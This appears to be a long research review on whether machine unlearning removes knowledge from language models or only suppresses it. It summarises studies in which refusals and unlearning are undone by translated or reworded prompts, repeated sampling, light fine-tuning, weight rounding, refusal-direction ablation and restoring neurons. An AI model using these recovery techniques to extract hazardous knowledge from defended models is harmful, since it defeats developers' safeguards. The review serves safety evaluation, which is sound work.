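Many developers would argue that a model has forgotten enough if it reliably withholds the information, because people are harmed by what a model outputs. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often sufficient when the aim is only to control outputs, but they object to treating it as the removal of training influence. A model that withholds information on a fixed set of prompts may still reveal it on other prompts or after further training, and it keeps any capabilities derived from that information.

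Which side is right depends on who needs protection and from what. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out a home address cares about its answers, so a refusal backed by a filter may be enough if the company controls all access to the model. A refusal doesn't help the owner of the mathematical solutions, whose loss was that a competitor acquired the skill. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the refusal away.

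Another objection is that the retrained model may not be what anyone wants. Without the deleted facts, it may make up plausible false ones, and a developer may prefer that it say "I don't know". Yoon and colleagues answer that unlearning doesn't guarantee accuracy, and that a developer who wants abstention should say so and test for it. Others object that retraining is infeasible for large models. Yoon and colleagues reply that a developer can use a stand-in, such as the last version saved before the disputed data was added, as long as its limits are clear.

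A milder proposal is to keep "unlearning" as a general word and add qualifiers, as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this if each qualifier comes with a fixed reference and fixed tests. Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied with the existing pair "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because it is unclear whether the words describe a method's input or its result. A method that receives a list of examples may change nothing, remove only those examples or remove a whole concept, and people could call all three "data unlearning". Both groups ask authors to state which model their unlearned model should match, which seems more useful than agreeing on a word.

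### What it takes to have a capability

A developer who wants to remove a capability also has to know when a model has it. Barez and colleagues distinguish local knowledge from capabilities that combine many pieces of it, but that distinction doesn't provide a test for whether a model has a capability. They expect developers to revise their definition of the target repeatedly because harmful capabilities keep appearing in new forms, much as designers revise a reward function when a system finds an unforeseen way to score points.

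In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They reach this definition by showing where simpler ones fail. One success is not enough, because a program that picks every token at random will sometimes produce a correct proof. Reliable success is not enough either. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will be right every time without doing any addition. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted Harding and Sharadin's definition.

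Harding and Sharadin say that a model "tries" to add if addition is the best explanation of its output. They don't claim that models have intentions. They suggest checking this explanation by changing the question. The answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when "+" is replaced with "plus". The model that follows the instruction to output 57 fails the check because it still outputs 57 when the sum is 58.

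The evaluator then tests the model on many questions under several sets of background conditions, such as different prompt wordings or ways of sampling the answer. For each set, the evaluator discards the outputs that are not attempts and counts successes among the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. Failure under other conditions does not count against it, just as a person who can recognise a forged vase does not lose that skill in bad light.

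When a model refuses a task, the evaluator doesn't count the refusal as an attempt and looks for conditions in which the model does attempt the task. Harding and Sharadin think that the usual training for harmlessness, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves its success rate when it tries unchanged. As evidence, they note that this training changes the model little compared with the training before it, and that a cleverly worded prompt or some further training can undo its effects. If an external filter blocks every harmful output, the product as a whole lacks the ability, but the model inside still has it.

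The definition is hard to apply if refusal training works so well that no prompt ever produces an attempt. It would be natural to say that the model has lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true, and Harding and Sharadin are not sure that the sentence even has a definite truth value in such a case. They consider requiring that the model could succeed by trying something it has a real probability of producing. Under that requirement, a perfect refusal does remove the capability from this particular model. On their account, further training would produce a different model, but if very little training brings the ability back, they take that as indirect evidence that the original model had it.

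**A model that answers only in another language.** Liao and colleagues asked a model that had gone through NPO how one kind of bacterial secretion system differs from similar structures. In English it produced meaningless characters, but when they translated the question into Spanish, it revealed the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. The gibberish would not count as an attempt, because it doesn't respond to the details of the question, and a Spanish prompt is another background condition. If the model answered many such questions correctly in Spanish, it would have the capability, however badly it did in English. One question can't establish that, but it does show that the English result was poor evidence of removal.

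Harding and Sharadin also allow narrower claims about a model's abilities in a particular use. If a product accepts only English, the evaluator should leave out Spanish prompts, and the model may lack an ability in that product while having it in general. If the model's weights are published, the narrower claim gives little assurance, since anyone can write the prompt in Spanish.

If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, whether it has the capability depends on what it does the other nine times. If it refuses nine times and succeeds the one time it tries, all its attempts succeed, although one attempt is weak evidence. If it tries every time and fails nine times, it doesn't do the task reliably, and for most purposes it lacks the capability. But Harding and Sharadin let the threshold depend on the task, and for something like hate speech even one success may be too many.

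Repeated sampling strengthens the case for a low threshold. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.1, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$, and at least one of 64 with probability above 0.998. Repeated sampling helps an attacker most when successes are easy to recognise. An attacker who wants a working exploit can run all 64 programs and keep one that works, but has no quick way to find the correct recipe among 64 different ones.

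Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how much an unlearned model reveals when it is asked the same question repeatedly. They draw $k$ answers, score each by how much it reveals of the answer the model was meant to forget, and take the expected value of the highest score. On questions from TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, this value rose sharply with $k$ for almost all the methods they tested. Standard evaluations miss this because they usually check only the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

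But judging a model by the best of many samples can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. One MUSE question is about the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly 666. The correct answer is 669, and the model retrained without the news articles also gave it in the most revealing of 64 samples. It may have learned the number from other data, or it may have guessed. A model that picks numbers at random from the 660s is right one time in ten, so it will almost certainly be right at least once in 64 guesses. A success rate of one in ten can therefore reflect a weak ability or none. To tell which, an evaluator can change the question, as Harding and Sharadin suggest, or compare the rate with the retrained model's.

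Researchers who build training data use a more practical definition. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test questions. This definition rightly gives little weight to one failed question, which may only show that the wording was ambiguous or that the scoring program misread the answer. For unlearning, though, it has a serious gap because it does not distinguish a model that always refuses from one that never learned the subject. Both fail consistently, and a developer who wants to remove a capability has to be able to tell them apart.

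### A twentieth of the forget set works as well

Triantafillou and colleagues ask what share of a concept's examples a forget set must contain before a method can remove the concept. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a relevant experiment, which ran RMU and NPO with small random subsets of the WMDP and MUSE forget sets. "Coreset" is an existing term for a small subset of a dataset that gives nearly the same result as the whole.

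RMU with the full forget set left the model at 30.5% on WMDP's biology questions and 57.5% on MMLU, about as good as Li and colleagues had reported. With a random 5% of the set, the scores averaged 28.0% and 56.7% over five draws. NPO gave a similar result, with 25.9% on the biology questions after the full set and 27.5% after 5%. Cleverer ways to choose the examples were hardly better than picking them at random.

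The small sets need more passes. RMU normally goes through the forget set once, but with 1% of the examples it took more than 70 passes to get a comparable result. Seventy passes through 1% of the data amount to about 0.7 of a pass through all of it, so the total amount of training hardly changes, but the method can do without the variety of the full set.

Untraining should remove only the influence of the examples a method receives. A model retrained without a random twentieth of the Harry Potter books would still know the rest and could continue many passages from it. But when Pal and colleagues gave unlearning methods small parts of the MUSE forget sets, the models' ability to continue the forgotten texts word for word fell much as it did with the full sets, so the methods removed far more than the influence of the examples they received.

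The methods may produce what looks like concept removal by making the model fail on certain words. Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words most relevant to the subject, then ran RMU on those words alone for 300 passes. This reproduced most of the effect on the biology questions. One of their sample texts describes which bacteria doctors find in urine samples, and after unlearning, the model continues it with gibberish. A model that had never seen hazardous biology could presumably continue it sensibly from ordinary medical writing. So RMU seems to make the model fail when certain words appear, which matches neither the reference for untraining nor the one for concept removal. The same explanation would fit NPO's failure to carry over from English to Spanish, although Pal and colleagues tested the keywords only with RMU.

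Pal and colleagues also suggest that the benchmarks may be partly responsible. The examples in these forget sets are so similar that a few may be enough to represent the rest, and the effect might shrink if the examples were independent. TOFU's invented authors would make a good test, because facts about one author can't be inferred from facts about another. If unlearning one author also removed the other nineteen in a forget set, redundancy could not be the reason. Pal and colleagues left TOFU out because they consider its score too coarse to rank methods that do well.

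Adversarial prompts brought back the forgotten biology to about the same degree whether models had been unlearned with the small forget set or the full one. But when Pal and colleagues fine-tuned NPO models on up to 600 unrelated examples, such as school mathematics problems, some of those unlearned with a small set recovered the biology faster and further than those unlearned with the full set. The rest of the forget set therefore had some effect that the benchmark score did not show.

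## Is the target erased or only hidden?

The mathematics problems that Pal and colleagues used contain no hazardous biology, so the models can't have learned it from them. The knowledge that came back must have depended on something that unlearning had left in the weights. This is suppression, where a model stops showing knowledge that its weights still hold. A suppressed model can give the same refusals and wrong answers as one that has lost the knowledge, so telling them apart requires another measurement.

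Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal through a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been 1949 instead, and the training texts said so. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. With $Y$ for the answer and $U(\theta)$ for the unlearned weights, the condition is

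$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Nobody can compute $I$ for a large model, but a researcher can show that it is above zero by getting the answer out of the weights in a way that doesn't itself supply the answer.

### Refusing an answer and recognising it

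Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. For each question, such as the capital of Canada, a much smaller model then proposed candidate answers (Toronto, Vancouver, Ottawa), and Proud and Fram measured how strongly the refusing models favoured "yes" over "no" for each candidate. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing models ranked it first 90.8% of the time with no further training, compared with 96.2% for the intact model.

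An attacker would have gained little from this. Over all 159 facts, including those where the list lacked the true answer, the refusing models picked the true answer 83.7% of the time, while the small model's own majority answer was right 85.2% of the time. The choice may also have been easy, because a list drawn up by a model that is usually right may contain few plausible wrong answers. Proud and Fram add that they had looked at some of the facts while planning the experiment. Still, the models had stopped giving any direct answers, yet their rate of recognizing the true answer had fallen by only about five points.

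RMU gave a similar result. In the eight runs that edited the deepest layer, the models often failed to rank the true answer first as a completion, but the yes-or-no comparison still identified it for every fact. All 24 RMU runs did more collateral damage than Proud and Fram allowed, so even quite destructive edits left the facts recognisable.

Their third experiment, on invented facts about film directors, is weaker evidence. After Proud and Fram stripped the refusals from five defended models, the models answered at most 46% of the test questions correctly, compared with 57–61% for undefended ones. The same five models ranked the right director first among four at least 94% of the time. However, Proud and Fram had kept only attacks that left recognition at 90% or above, and they measured recognition and free answers on different questions. The attack was also meant to remove refusals, not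 to restore recall.

Hazardous knowledge shows the same split. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, confines the changes to directions in the model's activations that harmless questions from the same field hardly use. Qwen3.5-4B complied with 93 of 519 harmful requests before unlearning and eight afterwards, but its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusal and doesn't erase the facts. The results for SmolLM3-3B fit this reading. It complied with almost every harmful request beforehand, and the method hardly changed that, presumably because there were few refusals to strengthen.

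Ronchetti also trained the altered Qwen model on more hacking texts and saw no recovery in its multiple-choice accuracy. This is weak evidence of erasure because the accuracy had dropped by only about one point. Recovering half of that loss would have meant about a dozen more correct answers out of 1,987.

A low multiple-choice score can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that such tests may obscure how a model answers freely after unlearning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material. The figures here come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some models did hardly better than guessing when they had to choose a letter from A to D. When the researchers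 dropped the letters and compared the probabilities of the answer texts, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct text first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

### Near-perfect scores and reworded questions

Rewording a question can sometimes recover information a model seemed to have forgotten. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) used four methods to make a three-billion-parameter Llama model forget two of TOFU's invented authors. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, reached a forget quality of 0.999 out of 1. A second model then reworded the 40 questions about these authors in eight styles, trying again after failures. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as leaks. The leak rate was 74.7% after SimNPO and ranged across the four methods from 72.8%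 for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% without unlearning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presents the study as evidence of a gap between seeming to forget and resisting recovery.

The exact rates are doubtful. A person checked ten replies and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. Some correct answers may also be guesses. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model correctly gives an author's birthplace as Kuwait City, but it could have guessed this from the author's name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model retrained without the two authors would show how much guessing contributes, but the 87.5% comes from a model that had learned about them.

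The way the question is changed also matters a lot. Multiple-choice wording brought out the least in this study, with leaks in 45–70% of cases, even though Proud and Fram's models were best at recognising answers. Plain translations into seven languages leaked in only 2.95% of cases, but that figure rests on word overlap, so Gupta and colleagues advise against comparing it directly with the others. It still suggests that the answer Liao and colleagues got in Spanish was not typical of every model and method. A developer who finds no leak with one alternative format therefore has little evidence that the target was erased.

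### Retraining on some facts to see whether others return

Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to rule out guessing. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of different twentieth-century events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If accuracy on the untrained fifth recovers, the model must still have held those facts. The test works because a method often hides many facts through one shared change, so training that reverses the change for some facts also reverses it for the others.

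They measured

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of the retraining. They unlearned the facts as plain text but tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't succeed just by disturbing one format. On Llama 3 8B they tried gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the method had cost no more than 5% of the accuracy meant to stay. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. With RMU at a strength that pushed the retained accuracy down to 25%, most of the forgotten years still came back.

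Guessing contributes to both accuracies, so a recovery rate of 88% doesn't mean that exactly 88% of the knowledge survived. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, a model that had lost everything would score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 31%. It matters more whether the retraining itself raises accuracy. To check this, Deeb and Roger trained a model on some invented people's birth years and tested it on other birth years it had never learned. Its accuracy was 31.2% at best, not far above guessing.

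They also ran the test on a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. Unlearning cut accuracy on the target facts from 98% to 35%. Retraining on some of those facts raised accuracy on the others to 83%, so the test detected most of the hidden knowledge but not all of it.

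When the methods had to remove birth years that the model had learned through fine-tuning, recovery stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger tried only one such dataset, but fine-tuned knowledge may be easier to erase than knowledge from the original training, which is usually what a developer wants to remove. This is a reason for caution about TOFU, which also fine-tunes its facts into the model.

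Passing the test doesn't prove that the facts were removed. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't extend to capabilities such as programming, which can't be divided into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

Later work has questioned other recovery tests, including some that search for artificial inputs, made of numbers instead of words, that make a model produce the forgotten answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that such inputs can make a model output any information, so success doesn't prove that the model had stored it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) also examines fine-tuning tests and proposes "minimal information injection",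 the rule that a test should add as little information as possible. Deeb and Roger's design largely avoids this criticism, because the facts it adds don't help with the tested ones.

A newer method, from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025), filters out the representations that a fact shares with ordinary text before computing the unlearning update. The paper reports robust unlearning of WMDP facts, measured by accuracy after attempted recovery. So the 88% figure for the methods Deeb and Roger tested in 2024 may not be a permanent limit. Newer methods are still difficult to compare because, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no standard evaluation reliably separates suppression from real forgetting.

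### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to the weights doesn't have to rely on answers. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, feed the same texts to the original and the unlearned model and record the activations, $B$ and $U$. $Y$ is now whether a text belongs to the forget set, which is at most one bit of information. What each model's activations reveal about $Y$ splits into a part that only this model provides and a part that both provide:

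$$I(Y;B)=I^{B}_{\text{unique}}+I_{\text{shared}},\qquad I(Y;U)=I^{U}_{\text{unique}}+I_{\text{shared}}.$$

They call $I^{B}_{\text{unique}}$ the unlearned knowledge, because it was in the original model and is missing from the new one. $I_{\text{shared}}$ is the residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train one simple classifier on each model's activations to predict $Y$, and require the two to make the same predictions. These are their results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, in bits:

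| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the forget set | – | 0.002 | – |

The near-zero value for the retrained model is a good sign that the measure doesn't simply pick up differences in subject between the texts. However, the values are at best rough estimates. By the first equation, each sum should equal what the original model's activations revealed. The original model is the same in every row, so the sums should be equal, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89.

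RMU has the lowest estimated residual knowledge in this table, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of what it was supposed to remove. They had already noted that classifiers of this kind get poor results on RMU models that still reveal the knowledge under adversarial prompts. The classifiers read only activations, which RMU scrambles, so they can miss facts that remain in the weights. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound, so a low value can't certify removal, although they suggest it might. A high value is still somewhat useful as a warning, because the estimate correlated with the success of two known recovery attacks (0.60 and 0.45 for Llama) better than a standard test of whether a text was in the training data did (0.41 and 0.24).

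Shone and Dunlap looked for the mechanism in individual neurons, the units that make up part of each layer. According to 新智元, they found two patterns. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a trigger that disrupts the computation after it, which fits Pal and colleagues' finding that RMU could get most of its effect from keywords alone. The methods with the lowest multiple-choice scores tended to work this way. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR, the correct answer seems to form in the middle layers, and then neurons near the output suppress it.

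In a few of the models, the researchers returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the correct answers ranked first again. For two other methods, they removed a single direction from the model's internal signal, and the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. One direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so removing it must have uncovered answers that the model still held.

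The size of an internal change is much weaker evidence of erasure. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how much unlearning altered the sensitivity of a model's loss to its weights. On WMDP's hazardous texts, RMU changed this sensitivity by about 7%, while three other methods changed it by less than 0.1%. But they caution that even a large shift doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

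### What rounding can undo

Storing a model's weights at lower precision can reverse part of the unlearning. Researchers often train with 32-bit weights, while developers publish and run models with 16 bits or fewer. The usual 16-bit format drops any change smaller than roughly 0.2–0.4% of a weight. Near 0.0123, for example, the values it can store are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding undoes a change of 0.00001 but not one of 0.0001. Unlearning is vulnerable to this because its methods often keep changes small to limit damage to the model's other abilities.

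Four-bit formats have only 16 levels, so much larger changes can vanish in rounding. Proud and Fram cite *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that rounding to four bits restores unlearned information. This is unusually clear evidence of suppression, because rounding adds no facts.

In their own tests on programming, Proud and Fram compared 32-bit models during unlearning with the 16-bit copies saved from them. Unlearning lowered the log-probability of the target code 2.3 to 7.2 times as much in the 32-bit models as in the copies. The arithmetic also differed between the two, so rounding the weights may not explain the whole difference. A follow-up with four methods was inconclusive.

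Rounding can also hide a recovery. Rounding to 16 bits appeared to remove 82% of the gain from the gentlest attempt to restore the lost programming skill, though the uncertainty was wide. Stronger attempts kept nearly all of their gains. An evaluator who tried only the gentlest attempt could therefore mistake a suppressed skill for an erased one. Proud and Fram recommend testing a model in exactly the precision and set-up that people will use.

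### When hiding may be enough

A company that keeps its weights private may not need to erase information from them. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that the information is hard enough to reach. For such a company, the drop from 93 harmful answers to eight that Ronchetti reports is a gain, even though the facts remain in the model.

It is difficult to know how hard the information is to reach. Gupta and colleagues reached it using only reworded questions, which any customer can type. Deeb and Roger note that evaluators can't try every prompt and have overestimated models' resistance before. The company itself can also undo the suppression by rounding the weights to save computing costs or fine-tuning the model for a new product.

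Once a model's weights are public, refusals trained to resist one attack can still fail under another. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing even when someone removes the internal direction associated with refusal. Under that attack, these models kept at least 89% of their refusals, while models with ordinary refusal training kept none. Under fine-tuning, refusals failed in all the models at the smallest amount of training the researchers measured. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". They tested harmless facts and skills on models of at most eight billion parameters, so the result may not apply to weapons knowledge in the largest models. They don't expect any change to the weights to make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model. The practical aim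 is to make recovery as difficult as possible.

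## Can a removed ability be rebuilt from what is left?

Even if a developer erases the target so thoroughly that no attack on the weights brings it back, the model might still work it out again. Barez and colleagues expect this for chemical synthesis and hacking. They argue that such abilities consist of simpler parts, such as reading code and knowing how networks operate, which the developer keeps because they have harmless uses. A capable model can then combine these parts again when asked.

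The argument doesn't cover every target. A model can't derive a stranger's phone number from general knowledge, so it can't rebuild the number once it has been removed. For other targets, the outcome depends on how well the model recombines what it still knows, and on whether the developer can accept losing some of that knowledge too. Both questions are easiest to study with simple facts, because logical rules determine exactly which facts follow from others.

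### Deleting the facts that imply a fact

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact deeply unlearned when nobody can deduce it from the facts that the model still has. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the ones a method removed and $R$ a set of logical rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K\setminus U,R)$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by applying the rules repeatedly. Deep unlearning of a fact $k$ requires

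$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,R).$$

Take a small family in which the target is "Ana's child is Ben". The model also knows these facts:

- Ana's husband is Carl.
- Ben's father is Carl.
- Ana's child is Dora.
- Ben's sister is Dora.

If a husband's children are also his wife's and siblings have the same parents, the two facts about Carl imply the target, and so do the two about Dora. The developer therefore has to delete the target, one of the facts about Carl and one of the facts about Dora, which leaves four choices. Deleting the facts about Ana's marriage and her other child removes two non-target facts about Ana. Deleting the facts about Ben's father and sister removes two about Ben instead, and the remaining choices remove one about each. Wu and colleagues call each of these a minimal deep unlearning set, because restoring any fact in it makes the target deducible again. All four sets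 meet the definition equally well, so the developer has to decide whose facts matter less.

Larger families give more choices of which facts to delete. Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules. For more than half of the facts, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to delete, and removing a single fact could require deleting more than ten.

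They taught this material to four language models and tried four unlearning methods on 55 family facts, one at a time. For each attempt, they found the minimal set that the method had come closest to removing. Recall is the share of that set that the method removed, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept. No method averaged 0.8 on both. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which kept 77% of the other facts when recall reached 0.8. A recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard, because the target can still be deduced if part of the set remains. For example, a method that removes only the target and Ana's marriage has a recall of two thirds, but the target still follows from the facts about Dora.

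These methods received only the target fact, so they could not identify which other facts to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looks for those facts first. Its procedure questions the model to find chains of facts that lead to the target, and uses a language model to check that each chain supports it. It then gives each fact a weight, which is higher if the model is more confident of the fact, and selects the set with the lowest total weight whose removal would break every chain it found.

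The test used 100 facts about Harry Potter characters. On Gemma4-31B, NPO with a retain term scored 0.387 when given only the targets to forget, where 1 means that every chain is broken. Adding all the supporting facts to the forget set raised the score to 0.999, but the model then gave its original answer to only 20% of questions about neighbouring facts, compared with 93% when only the targets were removed. The minimum cut did less damage, keeping 84% of those answers, but it scored 0.583 and left many chains intact. The search for chains had also missed some, since it found 1,376 valid chains for this model while a reference built from the novels contained 2,794. A chain counts as broken when the model gets one multiple-choice question about it wrong, which could also happen if the model merely suppresses the fact.

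### Clues in the training data and in the prompt

Many inferences don't follow strict rules. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. These facts don't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, since meteorites also make craters, but they make it very likely. When a fact rests on many such clues, deleting a few of them isn't enough to prevent the inference, because the remaining clues still support it.

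Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that models can infer a fact from clues scattered across their training data. They fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and one city that appeared only under a code name. No single example identified the city. Afterwards, the model could name it and answer questions about it without seeing the distances again or writing out its reasoning. This was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns. Still, a model retrained without any document that states a fact may learn that fact from the documents that remain.

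*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to restore a removed ability. Language models can use information that appears only in the prompt, so someone can supply the removed knowledge in the conversation, and the model can use it as if it had never been removed. The paper concludes that even exact unlearning can't control what a model does unless the developer also filters its inputs and outputs.

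A person who can supply a single missing fact doesn't need the model for it, but a person with a description of a method may lack the skill to carry it out and so still need the model. The threat in that case depends on how much the person has to supply, which an experiment on computer algorithms has measured.

### Can models reinvent algorithms they have forgotten?

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three small open models forget 20 classic algorithms, one per run. The algorithms ranged from Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors to Strassen's for multiplying matrices. Two of the models were versions of Qwen3-4B, one that reasons at length before it answers ("Thinking") and one that doesn't ("Instruct"). The third was Gemma-4-12B, which also reasons at length.

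The unlearning began by fine-tuning the model on refusals to questions about the algorithm. The model then wrote 16 answers to each question, another model judged them, and training favoured readable answers that revealed nothing about the target. Afterwards, an average of 90–96% of answers to test questions revealed nothing about it.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the model programming problems that called for the missing algorithm or a variant of it. The model could run code, and its solution had to pass every test within a time limit based on the target algorithm's speed. After a failure, the same model commented on what had gone wrong and tried again. They ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step description in ordinary language. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, averaged over the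 20 algorithms.

| Model | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the algorithms and never recovered the other nine. They recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated 2 or 3 on a programming site's difficulty scale, and none of the six rated 4 to 7. General hints helped only a little. With step-by-step hints, both reasoning models recovered every algorithm at least once, and the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Instruct did slightly better than its original version with the same hints (46.6% against 44.8%). So forgetting makes little difference on average when the conversation supplies the whole idea, as Shumailov and colleagues imagine,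 but these models usually fail when it supplies only a general direction.

Unlearning is not the same as retraining, however, and the difference could bias the results in either direction. Some of the successes probably came from memory rather than reinvention. After unlearning, Gemma-4-12B still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes through a network, in 26% of its test answers. It then solved 88.3% of the Dijkstra problems without hints, compared with 52.3% for the original model. Because of such leftover knowledge, Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent without prior exposure.

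But the rates may also be too low. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge had to penalise any answer that correctly described the core mechanism, even if it didn't name the algorithm. Training could therefore have taught the models to avoid the idea even when they might have reached it by reasoning. Zhao and colleagues kept the programming problems out of the unlearning data to reduce this risk, and the results with hints show that the models could still write the code. But a step-by-step hint supplies the idea, so success with one doesn't show that the model could still reach the idea on its own.

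A second experiment shows how easily a model can fail at something it knows. Zhao and colleagues left the weights unchanged and only blocked the models from producing tokens that begin the names of algorithms. The success rate on Pollard's rho, a method for factoring numbers, fell from 75.0% to zero in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 88.3% to zero in Gemma-4-12B. Two larger models, with about 30 billion parameters, still solved 37.5% and 62.5% of these problems. Across all 20 algorithms, the four models' success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points. A score of zero in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the parts it would need to rebuild the ability.

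Zhao and colleagues conclude that current systems have limited ability to invent foundational algorithms. But they tested models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and those results can't establish the same for the largest models, which worry developers most. The experiment gives some support to a narrower claim, that a model of the size tested can rebuild simple methods from what it retains but needs detailed help with harder ones.

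### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit a dangerous ability in a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. According to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. This is data filtering, not unlearning in the strict sense, but it also tests whether general skills can make up for missing specialised material.

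The effect was small. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. If the two K3.1 scores come from versions that differ only in the cyber data, more than four fifths of the improvement over K3 didn't depend on that data. However, the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and near the top of a scale, a drop of a few points can understate the difference on harder tasks.

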